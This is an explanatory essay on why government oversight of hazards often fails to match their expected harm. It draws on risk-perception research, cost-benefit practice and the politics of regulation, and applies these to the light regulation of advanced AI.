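# Why oversight of industries often fails to match expected harm, and what would tie it to risk for advanced AI

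## What it means for oversight to match expected harm

Governments oversee dangerous activities by, for example, licensing restaurants, certifying aircraft, requiring trials before a drug goes on sale and inspecting factories. Official doctrine in many countries holds that regulators should focus their effort on the most serious risks they face. Baldwin and Black (2016) sum up this approach, which has been central to British policy since 2005 and is also promoted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In practice, some hazards are subject to dense rules and regular inspection, while others that many experts consider far more dangerous are subject to little of either.

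Advanced AI is now a common example of oversight that doesn't match expected harm. In December 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that American AI companies faced less regulation than sandwiches. He said a new sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check its kitchen before the first sale, whereas a company about to release superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs nobody's approval (Kulp, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said washing machines and cartons of milk come under more safety rules than AI does (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*, 2026). Both comparisons are loose slogans, since California had already passed a law on AI safety disclosure when Tegmark spoke.

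Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, asks why AI should face less regulation than paroxetine, an antidepressant. She finds this odd because, by her account, most relevant scientists think the AI industry has a serious chance of destroying humanity. The difference cannot be explained by the reasons people give for leaving AI alone, such as that technology usually does more good than harm or that governments may regulate it badly, because those reasons apply to almost everything, including things that governments regulate heavily. Grace guesses that controlling numbers on a computer feels unnatural to most people. One reader objected that banking happens largely online and is among the most regulated parts of the economy.

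To choose between such explanations, we first need to define how much harm to expect from an activity and how much a state does about it.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the outcomes. If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and does harm h₁, and so on down the list, then

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Expected harm is the average harm over many imagined years. If a hazard has, in any given year, a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 9 per cent chance of killing ten people and a 1 per cent chance of killing a thousand, its expected harm is 0 + 0.9 + 10, or 10.9 deaths a year, even though nobody dies in most years. The least likely outcome accounts for over nine-tenths of that total.

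*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes a statement in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks AI companies to prove that they can hold the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, which he gives as the requirement for nuclear reactors. He says the companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. If, in the worst case, loss of control killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected harm at Russell's target would be 80 deaths a year. At one in ten, it would be 800 million deaths over whatever period the companies have in mind. Russell adds that the companies cannot justify their numbers, and with a gap this wide, an estimate of expected harm is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it.

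### Oversight intensity

Oversight intensity is how much a state does about a hazard, counting its rules, information gathering, staff, money and enforcement. No single unit measures all of these, so *The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2001) studies the "risk regulation regime", meaning the institutions, rules and practices that deal with one hazard, taken together. It divides a regime's work into gathering information, setting standards and changing behaviour. An earlier paper, *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999), uses the labels "detector", "director" and "effector". These resemble a heating system's thermometer, temperature setting and boiler, all of which it needs to control a room's temperature.

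Tegmark's inspector does all three jobs in one visit: she examines the kitchen, holds it to a standard (no rats), and keeps the shop from opening until it passes. Other regimes do only some of these jobs. The Express Tribune notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines the major AI models before release, but only under voluntary agreements. The institute may be good at detecting problems, but it has no binding standard to apply.

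Comparisons like Smith's encourage people to count rules, but the count is a poor measure of oversight because one rule may ban a product while another requires a form. It is also unclear what counts as a rule. A 2025 executive order set a "ten-for-one rule", which requires an agency to find ten old regulations to repeal for each new one it wants (White House, 2025). The order leaves the president's budget director to determine what a "rule" or a "regulation" is.

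A larger problem is that rules only set standards. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* of *The Government of Risk* distinguishes regulation "in the books" from regulation in practice, where information is gathered and behaviour is changed. A British case shows how much the two can differ. The Sex Offenders Act of 1997 required the police to record the names and addresses of people with convictions for sexual offences against children. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, interviewed police, probation and social services staff about what followed. Agencies shared more information. They also adopted written checklists for assessing released offenders, partly to make better decisions and partly so that officials would have a defence if someone reoffended. A few local authorities refused to house ex-offenders at all. The authorities resisted publishing the register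 because exposure might provoke vigilantes and drive offenders into hiding, out of reach of the people supervising them. Public debate was mostly about strangers, although the greatest statistical risk to children came overwhelmingly from family members. A count of statutes would record all this as one more rule, without measuring how much safer it made children, which could differ for each response.

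### Three yardsticks

"The most serious risks" can mean at least three things, and arguments about whether oversight matches harm often slide from one to another.

Oversight could be matched to any of three quantities. The simplest is total expected harm, the deaths, injuries or losses a hazard causes in an average year. The second is marginal risk reduction, the harm that one more unit of oversight would prevent, usually measured per dollar. The third is residual harm, which is what remains after markets, liability and existing rules have acted.

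Two invented hazards illustrate the difference between total expected harm and how much harm additional oversight would prevent. Hazard A kills 100 people in an average year. Hazard B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, so its total expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times that of Hazard A.

If a regulator had another $10 million, spending it on A would save one life. Spending it on B would cut the probability of the catastrophe by 1%, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, which would reduce expected deaths by ten, from 1,000 to 990. B is still the better use of the money, at $1 million per expected life saved compared with $10 million for A.

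Now suppose nobody knows of any measure that reduces B. B's expected harm is still 1,000 deaths a year, but spending the $10 million on it would save no lives, compared with one if the money went to A, so the ranking reverses even though neither hazard has changed.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B, a measure exists | Hazard B, no known measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
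| Expected deaths that another $10 million prevents | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost per life saved | $10 million | $1 million | no sum saves one |

A regulator who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible with a fixed budget should therefore use the second row. She should move money to the hazard where an extra dollar saves more lives, until an extra dollar would save the same number on either. Spending in proportion to the first row would give B ten times as much as A even if the money saved no one.

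B can still deserve oversight in the last column, because oversight includes gathering information. Suppose $10 million of research has a one-in-five chance of discovering the measure, which would then cost another $10 million to apply. The average cost is $12 million and the average saving is two lives, or $6 million per life, which is better than A. On these figures, the research is a better use of money than A whenever its chance of success exceeds one in nine. A hazard can therefore warrant a large research effort even when there is not yet a standard worth setting.

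Residual harm matters because the state is never the only thing keeping people safe. Customers desert a café that makes them ill, and courts award damages. Colin Scott, in *Regulating Everything*, counts market and community actors as regulators alongside governments and their rules. Professions also police their own members. *Risk Regulation, Management*, a paper for the Bristol Inquiry, a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at a hospital there, says this brings expertise and easily obtained information, but acknowledges that many people distrust it. If the makers of A, fearing lawsuits, cut its deaths from 100 to 20 unprompted, the case for state action would rest on the remaining 20. Fear of lawsuits would do much less to reduce the harm from B, because no company could compensate the families of a million people.

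This yardstick can serve as a baseline, on which the state does only what markets and courts leave undone. In *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) compared British practice on four hazards with a baseline of this kind, which they call a "minimal feasible response". For example, a householder can test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and pay to keep it out, but a pedestrian cannot avoid breathing the benzene in exhaust fumes. On this baseline, the state has more reason to regulate benzene, even if radon kills more people.

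### The price of a death

Regulators can use lives saved per dollar to choose which hazard to tackle next, but not to decide when to stop. For that, governments use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's costs with the monetary value of its benefits, including lives saved. The usual price for a death averted is the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, not the worth of a particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death among them.

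That sum is the current official American figure for transport. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page effective from March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that the approach is based on the idea that people already weigh safety when they choose jobs and buy products.

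If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the extra $10 million on hazard A is worth spending because it brings $14.2 million in benefits. For hazard B, the benefits are $142 million if a measure exists and zero otherwise. The figure for B deserves less trust because economists infer the value of a statistical life from small, everyday risks, which don't show whether a million deaths at once are exactly a million times as bad as one.

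American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Lisa Robinson, a Harvard specialist in the method. The rules for these assessments keep changing. The budget office rewrote its guidance, Circular A-4, in November 2023, but the White House order with the ten-for-one rule revoked the new version and restored the one from 2003. Agencies also argue over what dollar value to put on a life. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at twice the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

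Some analyses now leave out the benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency dropped its long-standing practice of putting a money value on health when it sets limits on air pollution. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency will consider only the costs to industry. If hazard A were analyzed the same way, the measure that saves a life for $10 million would be counted as a loss of $10 million.

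### Harm that rules already prevent

All three yardsticks need an estimate of harm, and the obvious source is the record of deaths and illnesses. For a hazard the state already regulates, that record shows observed harm, the harm that occurs with the rules in place. The value of the rules depends on counterfactual harm, the harm that would occur without them.

Food may look safe because inspectors check it. Milk is a good example, since Smith chose it as something too tame to need more rules than AI. If inspected milk killed five people a year and uninspected milk would kill 500, the rules would prevent 495 deaths a year, none of which would appear in any statistics. A ranking by observed deaths would put milk far below an unregulated hazard that kills 50, and a minister who relied on it might move the dairy inspectors elsewhere and cause the 495 deaths they had been preventing.

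That is a reason to keep the milk inspectors, but it doesn't show that more are needed. If the dairies already comply, spending another $10 million on inspections might save nobody.

The record of past harm is also a poor guide to hazard B, but for a different reason. A catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of not happening in fifty years, so its record would probably look the same as that of a harmless technology. For milk, an analyst can at least look for a comparison, such as an earlier decade or a country with looser rules, and try to allow for other differences. Nobody can do that for an event that has never happened, so its probability has to be estimated from near misses, engineering models or the judgement of people who know the technology.

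## The view that people misjudge risk

Few voters or legislators consult engineering models or records of near misses. They judge a hazard by what they remember hearing about it and how it makes them feel. On one influential view, this explains why oversight is uneven. Governments respond to public concern, which departs from expected harm in ways psychologists can predict, so the hazards with the greatest expected harm often don't get the strictest rules.

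### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began measuring what makes a hazard feel risky. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group), members of a service club and a panel of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion. The students and League members rated nuclear power the riskiest. The experts rated it much less risky, but rated X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier than the other groups did.

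The researchers then compared the ratings with the best estimates of yearly deaths, which they had for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to use "risk" to mean deaths per year. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only loosely.

The difference arose partly because lay people were thinking about disasters. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the next year, assuming 100 reactors. That amounts to 0.00165 expected deaths a year. This figure excludes later cancers, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein,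 1980) notes that official reviewers were certain the study had understated its margins of error. But even if the accident were a thousand times more likely, it would cause fewer than two expected prompt deaths a year.

People also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether those at risk accept it voluntarily, how new it is and how likely a mishap is to kill. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups ratings that rise and fall together, reduced the nine to two. Psychologists usually call them dread, which covers hazards that seem catastrophic and deadly, and unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale, but X-rays, which also involve radiation, did not. Dread and deadliness, together with people's own guesses at the deaths in normal and disastrous years,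 predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts' risk ratings were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

If rules follow these feelings, we would expect them to be strict for a new technology that people associate with mass death and lenient for familiar causes of death.

### Memory as a guide to probability

People rarely have statistics to hand, so they tend to judge an event as likely if examples of it come easily to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It often works, since common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but a film or a recent disaster can make a rare event memorable.

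Slovic and colleagues describe a test of this with 41 causes of death. The researchers told students and League members that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the toll for each of the other 40 causes. People knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 15 times as many. They thought murder killed about as many people as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism.

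A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles about murders as about diseases. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated strongly with people's estimates of how many it killed, even after the researchers adjusted for the true number (0.89 and 0.85). This doesn't prove that newspapers cause the errors, and the researchers point out that editors may print what readers already care about.

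People also worry less about a hazard as their memory of it fades. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily. A 1962 study of flood plains found that residents treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as roughly the worst they needed to worry about. If governments respond in the same way, they will tighten rules after a vivid event and do little about hazards that have not caused harm recently.

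### Neglect of probability

The availability heuristic leads people to get the probability wrong. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a separate error, in which strong emotion makes people ignore the probability, even when someone tells them what it is.

His clearest evidence is an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance, close to the expected loss in each case. Another group considered a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

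In an experiment closer to regulation, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half of the groups read a plain description, and half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain description, raising the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 increased the average payment from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, the average rose from about $133 to $241. In both cases, a tenfold increase in risk less than tripled the payment. The gruesome wording seemed to make people even less sensitive to the numbers, but that difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about the effect of emotion. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) later reported a stronger result in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, where payments to remove a vividly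 described arsenic risk did not vary at all with a tenfold change in its size.

Neglecting probability can also produce too little concern. People tend to sort hazards into "safe" and "unsafe". They treat a risk below some threshold as zero and will pay almost nothing to insure against it, but they will pay far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk above it. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Ignoring a tiny risk can be sensible for one person but makes less sense for a regulator, because a 1-in-500,000 risk of death across 200 million people means about 400 deaths.

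Some scholars object that lay people care about things a death count leaves out, such as whether the victims chose the risk and whether it falls mainly on the poor, and so aren't making a mistake. Sunstein accepts that these concerns are real but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement with experts. The electric shock result supports him, since fairness and choice are the same whether the chance of a shock is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The concern about disasters is harder to dismiss, because expected harm includes rare disasters that an expert who looks only at yearly deaths may miss. Lay people can therefore be right to count disasters, though they may still badly misjudge how likely they are.

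### How private fears become public demands

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how individuals' mistakes about a risk such as arsenic could spread until they change the law.

Suppose a newspaper reports a chemical in a town's wells, and a few residents say publicly that it is making people ill. Their neighbours know nothing about the chemical but think the alarmed residents may know something, so they become alarmed too. Each person who becomes alarmed makes the belief look better supported to the next, although nobody has added any evidence. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade and stress that joining one is not irrational.

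Other residents have doubts but keep quiet, or even join in, because they don't want to look callous. This is a reputational cascade. Because their doubts go unheard, the belief seems more widely held than it is. As more people talk about the chemical, examples of harm come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and still more people talk about it. The whole process is an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials who understand it can try to start one by focusing attention on a well-chosen case. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs".

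Their main examples are Love Canal (a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical dump), Alar (a chemical sprayed on apples) and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. They regard the public reaction to all three as excessive. Since they picked cases they thought had led to harmful regulation, the examples show that a cascade can produce bad rules, but not how often it does. They also say such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto problems that people have ignored for years.

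On this account, luck partly determines which hazards get rules. Two equally dangerous chemicals could end up with very different rules because only one had a striking incident and a capable campaigner. Sunstein (2005) uses the same process in *Precautions against What?* to help explain why countries fear different things.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Most of this research is about overreaction. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that people underreact to very rare catastrophes. He calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it.

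In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a set of slides for an OECD conference, Wiener (2010) sketches curves showing how public and expert concern vary with a hazard's probability. In this sketch, the public worries less than experts about familiar, frequent hazards and more than experts about unusual hazards with memorable examples. It again worries less than experts about extreme catastrophes of very low probability, for which there are no examples to remember. Wiener's possible examples of such catastrophes include a global pandemic, an asteroid collision and extreme climate change. The curves are not based on data, but the part about unusual hazards fits Slovic's findings on nuclear power.

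He gives two psychological reasons for the neglect. One is that the hazard does not readily come to mind, because no crisis has ever prompted people to imagine it. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment that shows how easily people overlook what is not in front of them. The researchers showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each one caused. Some students saw a version without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. Students who saw the full diagram put 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Those who saw the shorter version should have put about 47 per cent there, but their figure was only twice that of the first group. Car mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly, so relying on experts would not fully solve the problem.

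Wiener's other psychological reason is what Slovic has called mass numbing, in which concern grows much more slowly than the number of deaths. Hazard B from the previous section has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. If a million deaths feel only ten times as bad as a thousand, the catastrophe feels like 10,000 deaths, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of it feels like ten deaths a year. Hazard A, which kills 100 people in an average year, then seems ten times worse than B, although B's expected harm is ten times greater.

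The political reasons would apply even if everyone judged the risk perfectly. Preventing a rare catastrophe costs money now and brings a politician or a manager little reward before the next election or bonus. The threat of punishment is also weak, a problem Wiener calls underdeterrence. A bank that expects a government rescue has less reason to avoid a crash, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no court to hear the case or company to sue.

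Societies usually correct their mistakes after something goes wrong. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best reason to act in advance against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience of them, rather than that their probabilities are uncertain.

Wiener doesn't conclude that governments should try to prevent every imaginable disaster. The number of possible scenarios grows as their probability falls, and a measure against one catastrophe could make another more likely. Governments don't inevitably neglect these risks, either. His list includes the risk of bringing dangerous organisms back from space, and NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon because of it.

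### When dread wins and when neglect wins

These ideas lead to opposite predictions about a technology that is new and frightening but has never caused a disaster. If people react to dread and unfamiliarity, they will want strict rules, as critics of nuclear power did, but if they judge risk by the disasters they can recall, hardly anyone will ask for rules.

People will dread a harm they haven't experienced only if they can picture it. The atomic bomb gave them a picture of what nuclear power might do. Slovic and colleagues report that public opposition was already causing costly delays to American plants before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, raised similar fears. Scientists in the field raised hypothetical dangers and were at first praised for it. The most frightening scenarios then got the most publicity,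 and many people forgot that nothing had happened. Because of probability neglect, a very low probability will not reassure people once they can picture the harm vividly enough.

People neglect a risk only when they cannot picture the harm or when its probability seems low enough to treat as zero. Flood-plain residents, for example, knew what a flood was but could not imagine one bigger than any they had seen.

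The same person can also dread a hazard and neglect it. Slovic's researchers asked people how risky nuclear power was, as one item on a list, but people may fear a hazard whenever a researcher brings it up and never think about it otherwise. Legislators mostly hear from people who raise a subject unprompted, so for oversight to increase, people have to stay afraid after the survey is over.

### American opinion on AI in 2026

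Advanced AI fits both predictions. It is new and hard to understand, and films have often shown machines turning on their makers. But it has never caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries experts. If public neglect explained why AI has few binding rules, polls should show that most people are unconcerned.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

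*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which adds that the risk of powerful AI escaping human control and hurting humanity is becoming a more pressing concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 per cent say the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Even among those who expected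 AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent agreed, ScienceBlog reports.

Lack of concern alone therefore cannot explain light oversight. Concern also rose without a disaster. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then hardly changed. The rise followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The timing suggests that using AI, or hearing about it constantly, made its dangers easier to imagine, though the poll cannot show why people changed their minds.

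A defender of the perception view could reply that many people worry about AI when a pollster asks but then vote on other issues. Eileen Yam, a survey researcher, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that AI is not a topic that is "very front of mind" for the general public. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of people say they are not sure. Yam was talking about how to design surveys, so her remark is only indirect evidence about votes. The AP-NORC results don't settle the matter either, because they rank goals within AI policy, such as protecting workers and competing with China, and don't rank AI against prices or health care. The reply is plausible, but testing it would require a poll on which issues decide people's votes.

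There is better evidence that strong concern varies by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats call AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans, whose party holds the White House.

The public may also be worried about a different harm than experts are. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll covered by Semafor. Data centres, which people can see from the road, have become a prominent issue in major election races. A politician could respond to all of these concerns by helping workers and limiting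 data-centre construction, without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach to AI. Neither had done so by late September, when Labow found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

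## The view that political incentives and agency mandates decide

A rival explanation attributes uneven oversight to political interests and institutions. Even when the public is worried about a hazard, somebody has to draft a rule and get it past the people who would pay for it, and an agency needs legal authority to enforce it. On this view, two equally dangerous hazards can end up with very different oversight even if everyone judges both risks perfectly. The people who would gain from a rule may have a lobby in only one case, or Congress may have given an agency authority over only one of the hazards.

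### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and give 300 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The benefits total $3 billion, three times the costs. But each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend a $10 benefit, especially since people who do nothing would receive it too. If legislators respond to those who lobby them, they will reject the rule.

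The American political scientist James Q. Wilson built this reasoning into a scheme with four cases. In the late 1970s he sent students to study how regulatory agencies worked, because he doubted "capture" theory, which holds that industries end up controlling their regulators. According to Contemporary Thinkers' guide to the resulting 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson developed his theory of how policies distribute costs and benefits in the last chapter. The examples below are from a table on a Stanford website, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

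| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

Client politics is the easiest for legislators, since the winners lobby hard and the losers barely notice. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest because only the rule's opponents have a lobby, so the rule usually passes only if a campaigner, journalist or senator makes the public angry enough to outweigh the lobby's influence.

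Gustavsson (1980) stresses in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that the scheme sorts proposed changes in policy. The same hazard can therefore move from one case to another, as food safety did. When Congress debated meat inspection in 1906, the meatpackers expected to pay and everyone who ate meat stood to gain. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, set in the Chicago stockyards, had stirred public anger. But Congress made taxpayers pay for inspection, and the large packers found that a federal stamp reassured foreign buyers. An entrepreneurial fight had produced a programme with an industrial client, which made it more likely to last.

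Nuclear power moved the other way. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and a 1957 law limited their owners' liability for accidents. Utilities and reactor makers gained, while taxpayers and people living nearby carried the risk, as in client politics. By the early 1970s opponents had organised, often against a particular proposed plant, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

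A binding safety rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, falls under entrepreneurial politics because a handful of developers would pay for it, while everyone would benefit from a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Other AI policies fall into different categories. A tax break for a data centre is client politics, and a copyright dispute between AI companies and publishers sets two organised groups against each other. Wilson's scheme therefore predicts plenty of political activity about AI, but little of it aimed at preventing catastrophe.

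The companies that would pay have organised. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry therefore doesn't act as a single client, although the funding promised to Leading the Future is more than five times Anthropic's gift.

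Companies do not always get the policies they spend money to promote. In 2025, large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The moratorium would have taken some powers from state governments, so the industry faced opponents who were also organised.

### What voters reward

Elections might correct the imbalance, because the unorganised majority can still vote. Natural disasters offer a test, since governments spend both on preparing for them and on helping victims afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted payments to farmers for ruined crops as relief, and flood control and hurricane planning as preparedness.

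They asked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there had been higher over the previous three years. They compared each county with itself at other elections, which removed lasting differences such as a coastal county's greater exposure to hurricanes. They also adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in the county, and an extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term, when voters could most easily have known whom to credit.

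Yet preparedness appears to have saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they also counted later cycles, allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out, the total saving was about $15 per dollar. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

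The $15 is an average, but marginal risk reduction depends on how much the next dollar saves. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar would have saved less if officials had already paid for the most urgent projects. Even so, the return would have to fall by more than nine-tenths before another dollar spent on preparedness saved less than a dollar.

Voters also rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no detectable support. Voters may have been responding to the money they received rather than preferring relief to prevention.

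Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election returns cannot show what voters want. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran another survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. Most wanted to spend more on prevention even if taxes rose, and some mentioned prevention before they were asked about it. The sample was not random, but the researchers also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

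Both findings can be true. Voters who want stronger levees cannot reward a president for a levee they have never heard of, but they do hear about relief, because it arrives while the disaster is still in the news. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment, found the public equally interested in both. Legislators with that mistaken belief have little reason to fund prevention, or to publicise it when they do.

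The same problem would be worse for AI. People can see a levee, and a flood will test it, but a rule that prevented an AI catastrophe would give voters nothing to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also points out that many of the details that bear on a model's safety are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Most Americans say they want the government to do more about AI, but they would struggle to judge whether an administration was managing the risks carefully.

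### Why nobody analyses a decision not to act

American agencies must compare the costs and benefits of their major rules. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, explains why this requirement doesn't steer them towards the largest risks, including those voters overlook.

An agency always has more possible tasks than its staff can do. To choose among them, officials look at what the law requires, which lawsuits they face, what Congress will fund and what the White House wants. Lobbying and well-publicised accidents also influence their choices. No one formally has to rank the tasks by how much good they would do.

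Cost-benefit analysis begins once the agency has decided to propose a rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the analysis and may ask for changes, usually small ones. It does not normally ask whether the agency should have worked on a different hazard. Judges also review only the rule before them and will not strike it down because another rule would have done more good.

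A decision to do nothing therefore requires no analysis. For hazard B, the rare catastrophe from the first section, a $10 million measure would bring benefits worth $142 million. The measure would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but no official has to carry out the test unless an agency proposes the measure.

The rest of administrative law also favors inaction. Unless an agency makes a rule, it doesn't have to collect evidence, answer public comments or expect to defend itself in court, where it can lose after years of work. In theory, a provision lets courts order an agency to act, but plaintiffs face such a heavy burden that Livermore calls it "nearly a dead letter".

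This would matter little if agencies regulated everything they could, as some economists expect of officials who want bigger budgets. Cost-benefit review would then only need to stop the bad rules. Livermore replies that a larger budget does not raise an agency head's salary and often brings more controversy. He accepts that agencies sometimes do too much, and that a president's priorities or a scandal can push them to act. His diagnosis is therefore most convincing for hazards that are not a presidential priority and have not caused a scandal.

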